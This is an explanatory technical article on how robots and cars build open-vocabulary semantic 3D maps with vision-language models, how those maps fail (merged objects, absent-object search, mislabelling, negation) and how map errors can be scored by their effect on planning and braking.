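# Safety and reliability of semantic 3D maps in robot manipulation and autonomous driving

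## How a robot builds a semantic 3D map and acts on it

A semantic 3D map is a three-dimensional model of a place that includes information about what each point, cell or object represents, such as a floor, table or mug. Robots that fetch, clean, deliver or drive use these maps to choose what to grasp, where to go and how much room to leave, so a wrong label or a missing object can lead to a wrong action. Earlier maps recorded only geometry. One example is the occupancy grid, which divides space into cells and records whether each one is occupied. Raychaudhuri and Chang (2025), in *Semantic Mapping in Indoor Embodied AI*, trace it to 1989.

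For most of the years since, semantic maps had a closed vocabulary, a fixed list of labels such as chair, table and door that their designers chose before training. An open-vocabulary map accepts searches in any words. Vision-language models, which are trained on images and text and can compare the two, made such maps possible. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the one most used in these maps. It turns a picture or a phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 in a common version), so that pictures and phrases with similar meanings get similar lists.

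### From camera images to a map

Suppose a household robot has driven round the kitchen with its camera on, and someone asks it to fetch the red mug. The camera recorded pairs of images, one showing colour and the other showing the distance to the surface at each pixel. The robot also has an estimate of where the camera was for each pair, usually from SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which uses the same measurements to work out both the robot's position and the shape of its surroundings.

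A segmentation model then cuts each colour image into regions that look like single objects, without naming them. *OVI-MAP* (Deng, Tombari and colleagues, 2026) also cuts along sudden jumps in distance, because two touching objects of the same colour can look like one in the colour image. Some systems start with names instead. *OVIP-SG* (Hao, Lan and colleagues, 2026) has a vision-language model list the kinds of object in view, and a detector then looks for each one. It keeps only names that recur across several frames, which removes hallucinated objects and, presumably, a few real ones that the camera saw only once.

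Each region now needs an embedding. CLIP produces one embedding for a whole picture, so the software feeds it a crop around the mug. A tight crop loses context, and Jatavallabhula, Kuwajerwala and colleagues (2023), in *ConceptFusion*, therefore blend the embedding of the crop, $f^L$, with that of the full image, $f^G$:

$$f^P = w\,f^G + (1-w)\,f^L$$

The weight $w$ depends on how much the region resembles the whole image and the other regions in it. The resulting embedding for the mug also contains a little information about the kitchen.

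Next the software projects the region into space. For a pixel $\mathbf{u}$ at measured distance $D(\mathbf{u})$, the 3D point is

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{T}\left(D(\mathbf{u})\,K^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}\mathbf{u}\\1\end{bmatrix}\right)$$

where $K$ describes the camera's optics and $\mathbf{T}$ its position and orientation. With invented numbers: a mug pixel 80 columns to the right of the image centre and 60 rows below it, at 1.2 m and with a focal length of 600 pixels, lands 16 cm to the right of the camera's axis, 12 cm below it and 1.2 m ahead. $\mathbf{T}$ moves that point into the map's own coordinates. An error of one degree in the camera's heading shifts the mug by about 2 cm at this range and by 9 cm at five metres, which is roughly the width of a mug.

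The mug appears in many camera images, so the software has to work out which regions in different images belong to the same object. *ConceptGraphs* (Gu, Kuwajerwala et al., 2023) compares each new region with objects already in the map by adding two scores. The first is the share of the region's points that lie within 2.5 cm of the object, and the second is the similarity of their embeddings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The region joins the object with the highest total if that total exceeds 1.1. Otherwise, it starts a new object.

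With these settings, the robot can merge a kitchen knife lying flat on a table into the table the first time it sees the knife, and nobody can find the knife in the map afterwards. All the knife's points are within 2.5 cm of the tabletop, so the geometric score is 1. Unless the cosine between the embeddings is negative, the rescaled similarity is at least 0.5 and the total is at least 1.5. Hao and colleagues describe this failure and replace the geometric score with the volume the two objects share divided by the volume they cover together, which is tiny for a knife and a table. They also subtract a penalty when the labels disagree. Recall for the classes they targeted as prone to being merged this way rose from 15.8 to 43.2 per cent, which is still low.

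After the software adds a region to an object, it averages the region's embedding into the object's. Gu and colleagues weight every view equally. Deng and colleagues weight each view by the number of visible pixels and use only views that show the object from a new side.

### Searching for the mug

To search the map, the robot turns the phrase "red mug" into an embedding $q$ with the same model and compares it with the embedding $f_i$ of each object by cosine similarity:

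$$\text{sim}(q,f_i)=\frac{q\cdot f_i}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert f_i\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In an invented example, the mug scores 0.29, a bowl next to it 0.27 and the kettle 0.21. The robot goes to the mug because it has the highest score.

Even a correct match usually scores well below 1. According to *Modest-Align* (2025), images and their own captions in two large collections averaged 28.80 after CLIP's usual multiplication by 100, so 0.29 is an ordinary score for a correct match. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) puts the median gap between the right description of an image and the best wrong one at only 0.005. That figure is only a rough guide here, because it compares one image with many phrases, whereas a map search compares one phrase with many objects. The mug's lead of 0.02 is comfortable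 by that standard.

It does not take much to lose it. Suppose four views of the mug gave identical embeddings, each scoring 0.29, and in a fifth view a tea towel half covers it. The fifth embedding scores 0.14 against "red mug" and has a similarity of 0.9 to the other four. With every view counting equally, the averaged mug scores

$$\frac{4(0.29)+0.14}{\sqrt{4^2+1^2+2(4)(0.9)}}=\frac{1.30}{4.92}\approx 0.264$$

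and the robot brings the bowl. If the half-covered view counts half, as it would under a rule that weights by visible pixels, the mug comes out at 0.276 and wins again. Nothing in the kitchen has changed between the two cases. A line of averaging code decided what the robot picked up.

Some systems replace the cosine search with a large language model that reads a caption for each object. Gu and colleagues found that this worked better for indirect requests. When the request was for something to hold a broken zipper together for a while, the CLIP search returned a backpack, while the language model returned a roll of tape. But the language model relies on the captions alone, and about three in ten of them were wrong.

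### What the planner receives

The search result goes to the planner, which turns the map and a goal into a path or a motion. Gu and colleagues send the object's 3D pose (its position and orientation) to grasping or navigation software. When asked for a "cuddly quacker", their Spot robot grabbed a toy duck and put it in a box. This kind of hand-over leaves out the search scores, so a gripper receives the bowl's coordinates without any indication that the mug scored only 0.006 lower.

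The planner also needs information about what to avoid. For a wheeled robot this is usually a costmap, a floor plan that assigns each cell a penalty for driving over it and marks some cells as forbidden. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues surrounded a small wheeled robot with household objects. They used a language model to classify, from the objects' captions, which ones the robot could safely push or drive through, and added only the others to the costmap as obstacles. The robot got out by driving through a curtain and pushing a basketball, and it kept clear of bricks, an iron dumbbell and a flower pot. The result is impressive, but it also means that the robot was permitted to drive into an object because its caption contained the word "curtain".

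### Forms of map and what they leave out

The densest maps attach an embedding to every point or cell. In *ConceptFusion*, each point has a position, a surface direction, a confidence count, an embedding and optionally a colour. Such a map can highlight everything that resembles a mug, but it doesn't record where one object ends and the next begins, so it cannot be used directly to count the mugs. It also takes a lot of memory. If each embedding is 512 four-byte numbers, a million points need about 2 GB for the embeddings alone, compared with 200 kB for a hundred objects with one embedding each.

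Some semantic maps save space by storing only a list of objects. The map in *Vision-Language Grounded Semantic Navigation for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) is a text file of labelled 3D points, each with a confidence score and the number of times the robot saw it. The robot searches the file by matching strings. This format is compact and easy to inspect, but it leaves out shape. A table is stored as one point, with no edges for the robot to steer around. String matching also loses some of the benefit of an open vocabulary, since a search for "cup" does not find "mug". *RoboAtlas* (2026) falls between an object list and a dense map, distilling millions of cells into a dictionary of objects with descriptions and spatial properties. The language model reasons over the dictionary without access to the cells, so it cannot find an object that the distillation dropped.

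A 3D scene graph stores the map as a network. In their survey *3D Scene Graphs*, Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues (2026) define it as a set of nodes, each tied to the part of space it occupies, and edges for the relations between them, such as a mug being on a table or a switch controlling a lamp. Many graphs have layers, from building down through rooms and places to objects, which suits instructions such as "the mug in the upstairs bathroom". Rotondi and colleagues note that most systems keep a single estimate of the world, although partial views and uncertain matching between views could fit several. They also describe how errors in the early steps produce duplicated, fragmented or missing nodes, and then wrong edges between them.

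An occupancy grid maps space rather than objects, so it can mark a cell as filled even when the system can't identify what fills it. Many versions also distinguish empty cells from cells that no sensor has seen. A plain grid doesn't record what fills a cell. A semantic grid labels each filled cell, usually from a fixed list, but may still not separate two parked cars that touch. A two-dimensional grid also omits height, so a tabletop at the level of the robot's arm may appear as four legs with free space between them. Driving systems often use a bird's-eye view, a related top-down grid that a neural network computes from the vehicle's cameras and other sensors. Raychaudhuri and Chang point out that this grid typically covers only the vehicle's surroundings and is rebuilt frame by frame rather than kept.

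Hybrid maps try to combine the strengths of dense and object-level maps. *FUS3DMaps* (2026) joins a dense layer of cells with a layer of objects and uses the cells' embeddings to enrich the objects' embeddings. *Describe Anything Anywhere At Any Moment* (Gorlo, Schmid and Carlone) builds a scene graph on top of a geometric map, with a written description and a history for each object. A robot can use the graph to answer when it last saw a particular sculpture, but the system has trouble with questions about small objects.

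### Geometry and meaning

All these forms combine a geometric layer, which records that something is present, where it is and how big it is, with a semantic layer, which records what it is. The geometry comes from measured distances, while the semantics are inferred by a model from appearance. The two layers also fail in different ways, and many safety arguments for robots depend on treating them separately.

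Several systems keep geometry and meaning at least partly separate. Deng and colleagues build objects from image regions and their overlap in space, and compute embeddings only afterwards, so a mistaken embedding cannot merge two objects or split one. Hao and colleagues determine the free floor area from geometry and use meaning only to divide it into functional regions, such as a dining corner in an open-plan room. If a model mistakes the dining corner for an office, the robot searches in the wrong order, but the error does not mark a wall as free floor. Gorlo and colleagues find where a ground robot fits by sliding a robot-sized box through the occupancy map, and attach descriptions to those places later.

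The curtain experiment is different because the robot relied on a caption to disregard something that filled the space. This is sometimes useful, since a purely geometric planner treats tall grass and curtains as obstacles even when the robot could pass through them. But a wrong label can then lead to a collision. If labels can only add caution, such as extra distance around a person, an error wastes time or removes the extra margin, and the obstacle stays in the map. Anyone assessing a robot should find out whether its software also lets labels remove obstacles.

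Geometric measurements can also be wrong or incomplete. Depth cameras are unreliable on glass and shiny metal, and their readings don't show whether a solid object is about to move.

### Why an open vocabulary does not detect the unknown

A semantic map can accept any word as a query without being able to detect unknown objects. Unknown-object detection means reporting that an object fits no known category, or that no object fits the request. A similarity search alone does neither, because some object always has the highest score.

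If the red mug is in the dishwasher when the search is repeated, the bowl has the highest score, 0.27, and the robot fetches it. The usual remedy is a threshold. For example, *Online Embedding Multi-Scale CLIP Features into 3D Maps* (2024) accepts only points whose similarity exceeds a set value. A threshold of 0.28 would reject the bowl, but it would also reject the real mug in the case where the tea towel had lowered its score to 0.264. No threshold can accept a mug at 0.264 and reject a bowl at 0.27. *Semantic Consistent Language Gaussian Splatting for Point-Level Open-vocabulary Querying* (2025) first takes the region most similar to the query, whatever its score, and applies a threshold only to how closely other points resemble that region. Another option is to check whether an object resembles the query more than it resembles filler words such as "object", "things", "stuff" and "texture".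 *Open-Vocabulary Online Semantic Mapping for SLAM* (2024) compared that score with plain cosine similarity and kept cosine similarity.

*Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) measures how often a search correctly reports that an object is absent. The test used 100 queries in each of eight scanned apartments, about 30 per cent of them for absent objects. The robot's memory stored images with camera positions rather than a full 3D map, but the search step is the same. Taking the top match never reports absence, because it always returns something. Letting a language model read the captions and decline to choose a match raised the rate only to about 9 per cent, partly because the model guesses. Given a sink and a bottle of cleaner, for example, it may infer that dish soap is probably there too. Running SAM3,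 a detector that first estimates whether the named object is in the picture, on the five best candidates raised the rate to 92.5 per cent. However, the search then found 64 per cent of the objects that were present, against 77 per cent with the language model alone. Hao and colleagues use a stricter standard for absence, in which the robot gives a negative answer only after it has looked from every planned viewpoint.

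The same problem appears when the robot labels what it sees instead of searching for something. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) argue that vision-language models still rely on a closed list, which is now the fixed set of words they compare each image against rather than a fixed set of training classes. They gave each model images with a word list that lacked the correct answer, so that every label it produced was an error. When the threshold for accepting labels was loose enough to keep 95 per cent of the correct labels from a normal test, roughly half of the labels the six image classifiers accepted were errors of this kind. When it was strict enough to make 95 per cent of accepted labels correct, the classifiers accepted less than 12 per cent of the correct labels.

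Miller and colleagues tried lengthening the list to cover more objects, but both ordinary accuracy and the rejection of unknown objects got worse. Adding nonsense words as decoys helped some models. With 2,500 nonsense words, one model's errors on unknown images fell by more than half, but its accuracy on known images dropped from 76.8 to 68.4 per cent.

A label can be wrong even when the system reports high confidence in it. Many systems convert similarity scores into percentages with a softmax, a formula that depends only on the gaps between scores. If an unfamiliar object scores 0.24 for "mug" and 0.22 for "bowl", and those are the only available labels, CLIP's usual scaling gives "mug" 88 per cent. Scores of 0.29 and 0.27 would give the same percentage because the gap is the same.

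The models Miller and colleagues tested are old by now, but the problem persists. Su, Huang and Chen (2026), in *OOVDet*, still find detectors giving known labels to objects outside the vocabulary with high confidence. They treat rejecting such objects as a separate task, with an extra "out of vocabulary" class and training examples made for it. A detector may also miss an unknown object completely, as *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) explains. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) found open-vocabulary detectors missing unusual objects that an image generator had painted into street scenes, and the misses depended more on where the object was than on what it was. For a map, missing an object may be worse than mislabelling it, since a mislabelled object at least has a position.

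The literature uses "open-set" for both abilities, which makes the distinction harder to follow. Jatavallabhula and colleagues call *ConceptFusion* open-set because the user can supply new concepts at search time, and Deng and colleagues use the word in much the same way. Miller and colleagues use it to mean rejecting objects that are not on the list. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, describes the two aims as closely aligned, which is a fair account of the history but doesn't help someone buying a robot. A buyer is safer ignoring the word and checking whether the system can answer "none of these" and whether its tests included searches for objects that were absent. Every query in Gu and colleagues' retrieval tests had at least one suitable object, so their scores don't measure how well the system recognizes that an object is missing.

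### What "unstructured" means

The gap between the two abilities matters most in unstructured places, where nobody can list the layout and object categories in advance. A warehouse with painted lanes and one type of pallet is structured, but a home is unstructured because people move things between the robot's visits, own objects that no designer anticipated, and leave them in heaps. Rotondi and colleagues add that many household things, such as built-in furniture and clutter, have no clear boundary, although most mapping methods assume separate, well-bounded objects.

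Indoor maps can be organised by room and floor, but trails and farmland have no walls to divide them. According to Rotondi and colleagues, researchers divide outdoor ground into terrain such as grass and asphalt, or into functional areas such as orchards and verges, and the choice is partly subjective. The categories also blur into each other, as where a path meets its verge, and the same patch of ground can be firm in August and muddy in November.

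Road work temporarily disrupts a road's usual structure. Cones and barrels replace the painted lanes, often while the old paint is still visible. Steel plates, trenches, hoses and half-unloaded machinery lie where the stored map shows open road, and a worker's hand signal may override a traffic light. The layout can change within a day, so a map that was fully correct at 8 a.m. may direct a vehicle into a closed lane at 5 p.m.

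## Measuring a map's errors and judging which are dangerous

A semantic map can be wrong in six ways. It can miss an object, contain an object that isn't there (a phantom), or give an object the wrong label. It can also get an object's position or size wrong, record a wrong relation between two objects, or keep an entry that is out of date. One software mistake can cause several of these errors. For example, if the software merges a kitchen knife into the table under it, the map loses the knife and gets the table's shape slightly wrong.

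How much an error matters depends on what the machine is about to do, as these invented examples show.

| Error | Robot arm | Indoor mobile robot | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Serious: knocks over a glass while reaching past it | Harmless if the glass is on a table | Serious: doesn't brake for a stopped vehicle |
| Phantom object | Harmless: closes its gripper on air and looks again | Minor: takes a detour | Serious: brakes hard in front of following traffic |
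| Wrong label | Serious: grips a knife as if it were a spatula | Harmless: drives round a chair labelled "stool" | Serious: predicts walking pace for a cyclist |
| Position wrong by 5 cm | Serious: pushes the mug over | Harmless within its usual clearance | Usually harmless |
| Wrong relation | Serious: pulls out a book with a vase on top | Minor: searches the wrong room | Serious: follows the traffic light for another lane |
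| Outdated entry | Minor: reaches for a mug that someone has moved | Minor: drives to a door that is now shut | Serious: follows a lane that closed this morning |

Researchers score most of these errors separately. Missed objects lower recall, the share of real objects that the map contains. Phantoms lower precision, the share of the map's objects that are real. Testers usually check relations as triplets, such as "mug, on, table", and count how often the correct triplet appears among the system's top predictions. Rotondi and colleagues point out that few datasets have reliable annotations for relations, and that comparing two whole graphs takes a lot of computation. Outdated entries are even harder to study, because most methods assume a scene that hardly changes.

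### What average scores leave out

The usual score for position and extent is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that the mapped object $A$ and the real object $B$ share, divided by the volume they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 when the mapped object matches the real one perfectly and 0 when the two don't overlap. If the map makes a 4.5 m car half a metre too long, the IoU is 4.5/5.0, or 0.90. If the map makes it half a metre too short, the IoU is 4.0/4.5, or 0.89. The scores are almost the same, but in the second case the map shows half a metre of the car as free space.

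Most papers report two summary scores based on IoU. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages the overlap. Average precision at 50 per cent (AP50) counts an object as found only if the overlap is at least half, and false detections lower the score. The two scores can rank maps differently. Deng and colleagues compared their map with a rival, OVO-SLAM, on Replica, a set of scanned rooms. OVO-SLAM had the higher mIoU, 42.7 against 36.3, but its AP50 was less than half as high, 23.6 against 50.8. AP50 is more relevant for a robot that has to pick up one object without disturbing the next, because it depends on separating objects correctly. Neither score shows which objects were mapped incorrectly.

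Recall has the same weakness. Missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers a detector's recall as much as missing a vehicle 10 m ahead on a collision course, an example given in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026).

The nuScenes driving benchmark can also miss errors in heading, because it matches predicted boxes to real objects by the distance between their centres. A box can therefore face the wrong way and still count as a match. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) notes that a penalty for wrong heading would treat pedestrians and trailers alike. A heading error of 10 degrees moves the ends of a 12 m trailer sideways by about a metre, possibly into the next lane, but moves the edge of a pedestrian by only a few centimetres. The paper proposes a score called planning-aware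 average precision, which measures distances between corners instead of centres. The score also leaves out objects hidden behind others, to concentrate on those that affect the vehicle's motion. Leaving them out is risky as a general rule, because a careful driver allows for a child hidden behind a van.

### Scoring an error by its effect on the plan

Another approach is to measure how much an error changes what the machine does. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network as a planner on about 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes, which covers 1,000 driving scenes in Boston and Singapore. The planner takes the surrounding objects and a simple street map, and predicts where the car will be over roughly the next four seconds, as a probability for each 30 cm cell. The test runs it twice, once with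 the true objects $o^*$ and once with the objects that detector $A$ found in the sensor data $s$. The score adds up the differences between the two predictions:

$$\text{PKL}(A)=\sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\,\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid A(s))\big)$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position $\Delta$ seconds from now, and $D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum P\log(P/Q)$ is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A perfect detector scores 0.

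Suppose only two futures are possible and, given the true objects, the planner assigns a probability of 90 per cent to driving on and 10 per cent to stopping. A phantom just ahead of the car might reverse these probabilities, giving a difference of $0.9\ln 9 - 0.1\ln 9 \approx 1.76$. A phantom 30 m behind the car might shift them only to 89 and 11 per cent, a difference of about 0.0005. Both phantoms would lower precision by the same amount.

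Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles at a time from each scene. The standard nuScenes score hardly depended on which five were removed, whereas PKL got worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast. In the worst-scoring moment they found on PKL for a leading detector of the time, a false detection directly ahead made the truck in front appear to be reversing. One of the best-scoring moments contained several falsely detected pedestrians, but they didn't affect the car because it was waiting at a light.

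Crowd workers also compared pairs of flawed detections and chose the one they thought more dangerous. They agreed with PKL 79 per cent of the time. PKL and the standard score disagreed on all 75 scenes, so this figure shows how PKL compares with the standard score but is weak evidence of how often PKL is right in general. Some workers' comments also suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

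The main weakness of this approach is that it depends on the planner. If the planner doesn't account for people on the pavement, a detector can miss all of them without penalty. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) adds that scores from different planners aren't comparable, and that testers should verify the planner before using it to judge anything else. The dependence is partly an advantage for someone approving a particular robot, because they can use that robot's own planner to find out which errors affect its plans.

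### Braking as a measure of harm

Newer scores often avoid the planner and use simple physics instead. Kaul and colleagues calculate how hard a car would have to brake because of each error. For a car closing on an object at speed $\Delta v$ from distance $R$, with a reaction time $t_r$ of 0.3 seconds and an object that holds its speed, the required deceleration is

$$a=\frac{\Delta v^2}{2(R-\Delta v\,t_r)}$$

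A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) must brake at about 1.1 m/s² to stop for a stationary car 50 m ahead, which is gentle braking. If the car were only 10 m ahead, the vehicle would have to brake at 7.1 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

For a missed object, the score is the highest deceleration required during the miss. For a phantom object, it is the average deceleration multiplied by how long the phantom lasts, which gives the speed the car would lose by braking unnecessarily. A third score measures how sharply the car would have to steer to avoid the object.

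Kaul and colleagues tested three detection systems on two driving datasets. Between 65 and 93 per cent of the errors fell below their thresholds for danger. These are the results for cars on nuScenes:

| System | Phantoms | Needless speed loss, total (m/s) | Missed cars | Braking demand from misses, total (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 7,550 |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 8,247 |
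| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 9,766 |

AB3DMOT produced fewer phantoms than CenterPoint but about 50 per cent more needless braking, because its phantoms lasted longer. BEVFusion, which combines cameras with laser measurements, had by far the fewest phantoms, but its misses required the most braking. Choosing a system by precision alone would therefore mean picking BEVFusion and getting the largest number of dangerous misses. The order changed on the other dataset, Argoverse 2, where AB3DMOT caused less needless braking than CenterPoint.

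The software checks whether a collision is physically possible but does not account for lanes, and roughly 90 per cent of the missed cars it rated as critical were outside the vehicle's path. An object mapped 2.1 m from its true position counts as missed, because the matching limit is 2 m. The speed totals are more of an index than a physical quantity. The worst single phantom scored 200 m/s (720 km/h), which is more speed than any car could lose. In one scene, a phantom that called for mild braking over 12 seconds scored 17.5 m/s, while one that called for hard braking over 1.5 seconds scored 9.5 m/s. A driver following close behind would probably consider the hard braking more dangerous.

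Still, the scores flag errors that older warnings don't. Time to collision, a common measure, is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. Of 3,237 misses that required braking above 3 m/s², 32 per cent had a time to collision of more than four seconds, so an alarm set at two seconds would not have sounded for them. Kaul and colleagues recommend the scores for finding cases worth examining, but say they are unsuitable for safety certification. The scores also require the true positions of all objects, so a car can't compute them while driving.

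Another recent score, USC, requires the predicted box to cover the whole real object as seen from the vehicle, so it distinguishes a car mapped too short from one mapped too long. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) checks USC against collision rates in a simulator where the vehicle reacts to what it detects. This is stronger evidence than agreement with human opinion. *EPSM* (2025) scores object detection and lane detection together, because an error in one can change how much an error in the other matters.

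All of these scores are for driving. Household robots have no established equivalent, and Rotondi and colleagues report that researchers rarely measure directly how errors in a scene graph affect a robot's behaviour. Most papers test the graph and the task separately, often on different data. But a developer can apply Philion's idea to a kitchen robot without much difficulty, by planning the same hundred tasks on the robot's map and on a hand-corrected one, then examining every task where the two plans differ.

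### A more accurate map that is less safe

Suppose a kitchen contains 50 objects and two maps describe it. Map A is right about 48 of them, or 96 per cent. It omits a glass jug on the worktop and labels a carving knife as a spatula. Map B is right about 43, or 86 per cent. Its seven errors are mix-ups such as labelling a magazine as a book or a saucer as a plate.

Now give each error a cost, equal to the chance that it changes what the robot does in a given task multiplied by the harm if it does. With map A, the arm's path crosses the missing jug in one task out of five, and a broken jug counts as 100 units of harm. The robot handles the mislabelled knife in one task out of fifty, and a possible cut counts as 500. The expected harm is

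$$0.2\times 100+0.02\times 500=30$$

units per task. Each mix-up in map B affects one task in ten and wastes a few seconds, which counts as 1 unit, so the total is $7\times 0.1\times 1=0.7$. Map B is ten points less accurate and about forty times safer.

The severity weights are guesses, and people will dispute them in a real assessment. But they would have to be wrong by a factor of more than forty to reverse the result, so even rough weights are worth writing down. Which machine uses the map matters more than the exact weights. For a robot vacuum cleaner that never touches the worktop, errors involving the jug and the knife have zero weight, and map A is at least as good.

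### Testing open-vocabulary maps with OpenLex3D

These calculations assume that a tester can tell whether a label is right. This is harder with an open vocabulary, since "sofa", "couch" and "seating" could all be correct. Older tests avoided the problem by giving the system a short list of valid labels (20 for one version of the ScanNet dataset and 88 for Replica) and taking the best match. This makes a map look better than it is, because the system can't choose a word outside the list.

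Kassab, Morin and colleagues (2025), in *OpenLex3D*, replaced the short lists with between 1,000 and 3,000 words per dataset, and sorted the possible answers for each object into four tiers:

- **Synonyms** are correct names, such as "glasses" and "spectacles".
- **Depictions** name something shown on the object, such as "tree" for a cushion with a tree printed on it.
- **Visually similar** labels are wrong but understandable, such as "goggles" for glasses.
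- **Clutter** covers names that belong to a neighbouring object.

An answer that fits no tier is incorrect, and a part of the object that the map doesn't contain is missing.

The labels cover 23 scenes: eight from Replica, eight from ScanNet++ and seven from HM3D, a collection of scanned buildings. They include bedrooms, kitchens, offices, a laboratory and whole houses. Four people labelled each object. Kassab and colleagues recruited them directly, citing high error rates on online labelling platforms. The annotators looked at several pictures of the object and wrote as many names as they could for the first three tiers. Software then filled in the clutter tier by finding objects whose bounding boxes overlapped. If the same word appeared in two tiers, it went into the lower one. *OpenLex3D* has about 11 labels per object and 13 times as many labels per scene as the original datasets.

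The tests covered six mapping methods, with *ConceptGraphs* tested in two versions. *ConceptGraphs*, HOV-SG, OpenMask3D and a deliberately simple method from Kassab's own group (Kassab2024) store one embedding per object. *ConceptFusion* and OpenScene store one per point. The second version of *ConceptGraphs* had the language model GPT-4o name each object from up to four pictures and stored the embedding of that name.

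In the first test, the software compared each point's embedding with the full word list and took the five best matches. If any of the five was a synonym, the point counted as correct. In the second test, the software searched for objects by name, with 200 to 1,500 queries per scene, and the results were scored by AP50. This test covered only the methods that store separate objects.

| Method | Correct name in top five, %: Replica | ScanNet++ | HM3D | AP50 in search: Replica | ScanNet++ | HM3D |
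|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ConceptGraphs* | 41 | 26 | 27 | 11.3 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| *ConceptGraphs* with GPT-4o | 47 | 43 | 45 | 10.8 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| HOV-SG | 45 | 40 | 33 | 11.7 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| OpenMask3D | 43 | 27 | 31 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| Kassab2024 | 26 | 11 | 19 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| *ConceptFusion* | 32 | 29 | 23 | – | – | – |
| OpenScene | 44 | 16 | 18 | – | – | – |

Every method named less than half of the material correctly, even with five tries and with floors, walls and ceilings left out of the test. A robot usually acts on the first answer, and scores were lower when only that answer counted. On Replica, *ConceptGraphs* fell from 41 per cent with five tries to 18 per cent with one, and the GPT-4o version fell from 47 to 37. The search scores are lower still, partly because AP50 also requires the right outline. For many queries, no object in the map overlapped the right one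 by even a quarter.

The tiers help explain the failures. On Replica, between 16 and 30 per cent of the material was labelled as a neighbouring object, which suggests that the software had merged objects or included background in the image crop. A better vision-language model would not fix the merging. Missing material was more common in methods that divide the scene in 3D first. OpenMask3D, for example, lost 26 per cent of the material in HM3D. It relies on a segmentation model trained on a fixed list of objects, and the later open-vocabulary step can't name any object that this model misses.

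Kassab and colleagues also scored how each map ranked the whole word list. An ideal map would rank all the synonyms first, followed by the depictions and similar-looking objects. The GPT-4o version scored lowest on every dataset, at 0.63 to 0.68 out of 1, compared with 0.80 to 0.86 for ordinary *ConceptGraphs*. Its first guess was more often right, but when it was wrong, its other guesses were less useful. This matters for a robot that takes precautions for every label on a list of possible ones.

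These results are from 2025, and newer vision-language models may well score higher. The benchmark omits much that a robot needs to know, including materials, colours and small parts such as cupboard handles. It does not measure how harmful an error is, so labelling glasses as "goggles" and labelling a knife as a "spatula" would both count as visually similar errors.

### Pictures and printed words

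The depictions tier matters because a picture of an object and the object itself call for different actions. A robot looking for a dog should ignore a dog printed on a cushion. A car should not brake for a pedestrian in a bus advertisement, and a robot asked for an apple should not bring a juice carton with a picture of an apple on it. Sometimes the user wants the depiction, as when Gu and colleagues' robot answered a request for a "cuddly quacker" with a toy duck.

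Depictions accounted for only 0 to 3 per cent of the material in *OpenLex3D*, but a point counted as a depiction only if none of its five best labels was a synonym. A cushion labelled "tree" first and "cushion" fifth therefore counted as correct, although a robot acting on the first label would have treated it as a tree. The search results suggest that pictures have a strong effect, since most methods did much better when the query mentioned what was shown on the object, as in "ironman portrait", than when it only named the object.

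Printed words have a similar effect. Many of the pictures that CLIP learned from contain text, and it responds to written words as well as shapes. Goh and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) that writing on an object could outweigh the object's appearance and change its label. Other researchers have found that printed patterns can also mislead image models. These errors can occur without an attacker, because kitchens are full of packaging and roads are full of signs. Annotators for *OpenLex3D* could list readable words and brands as depictions. A tester can include objects with print on them and count how often the label matches the print instead of the object.

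The geometric layer offers a partial check on labels. A person on a poster is flat, and a toy car is much smaller than a real one, so comparing the label with the measured shape and size can flag both. This check helps little when a full juice carton is labelled "juice" in one view and "apple" in the next.

### Negation and word order

A tester should also vary the wording of the search, which *OpenLex3D* doesn't do. Kassab and colleagues used nouns because models that turn sentences into embeddings are sensitive to word order and can confuse sentences with similar structures but different meanings. This was sensible for a benchmark, but users ask for things like "the cup without a lid" or "the box under the lamp", and a map that does well on *OpenLex3D* can fail on both requests.

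The standard test for word order is *Winoground*, by Thrush and colleagues (2022). Each of its 400 items has two pictures and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". CLIP matched all the pictures and captions correctly in 8 per cent of the items, compared with 17 per cent for random guessing and 86 per cent for people. CLIP mostly ignores word order, so searching a map with it for "the knife beside the plate on the tray" will return much the same objects as searching for "the plate beside the knife on the tray".

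Models also handle negation poorly, for a related reason. The phrase "a cup without a lid" contains the word "lid", which pulls its embedding towards pictures of lids. Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested models on negation with 79,000 examples and found that they often did no better than chance. Training CLIP further on millions of captions with negations raised recall on negated searches by about 10 per cent and accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 28 per cent. These gains help only if the map uses the retrained model.

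A robot that misinterprets a negated request can choose the worst possible object. If someone asks for a snack without nuts, a search that ignores "without" favours snacks that contain nuts. Running each search with and without the negation shows whether the same object comes first in both cases.

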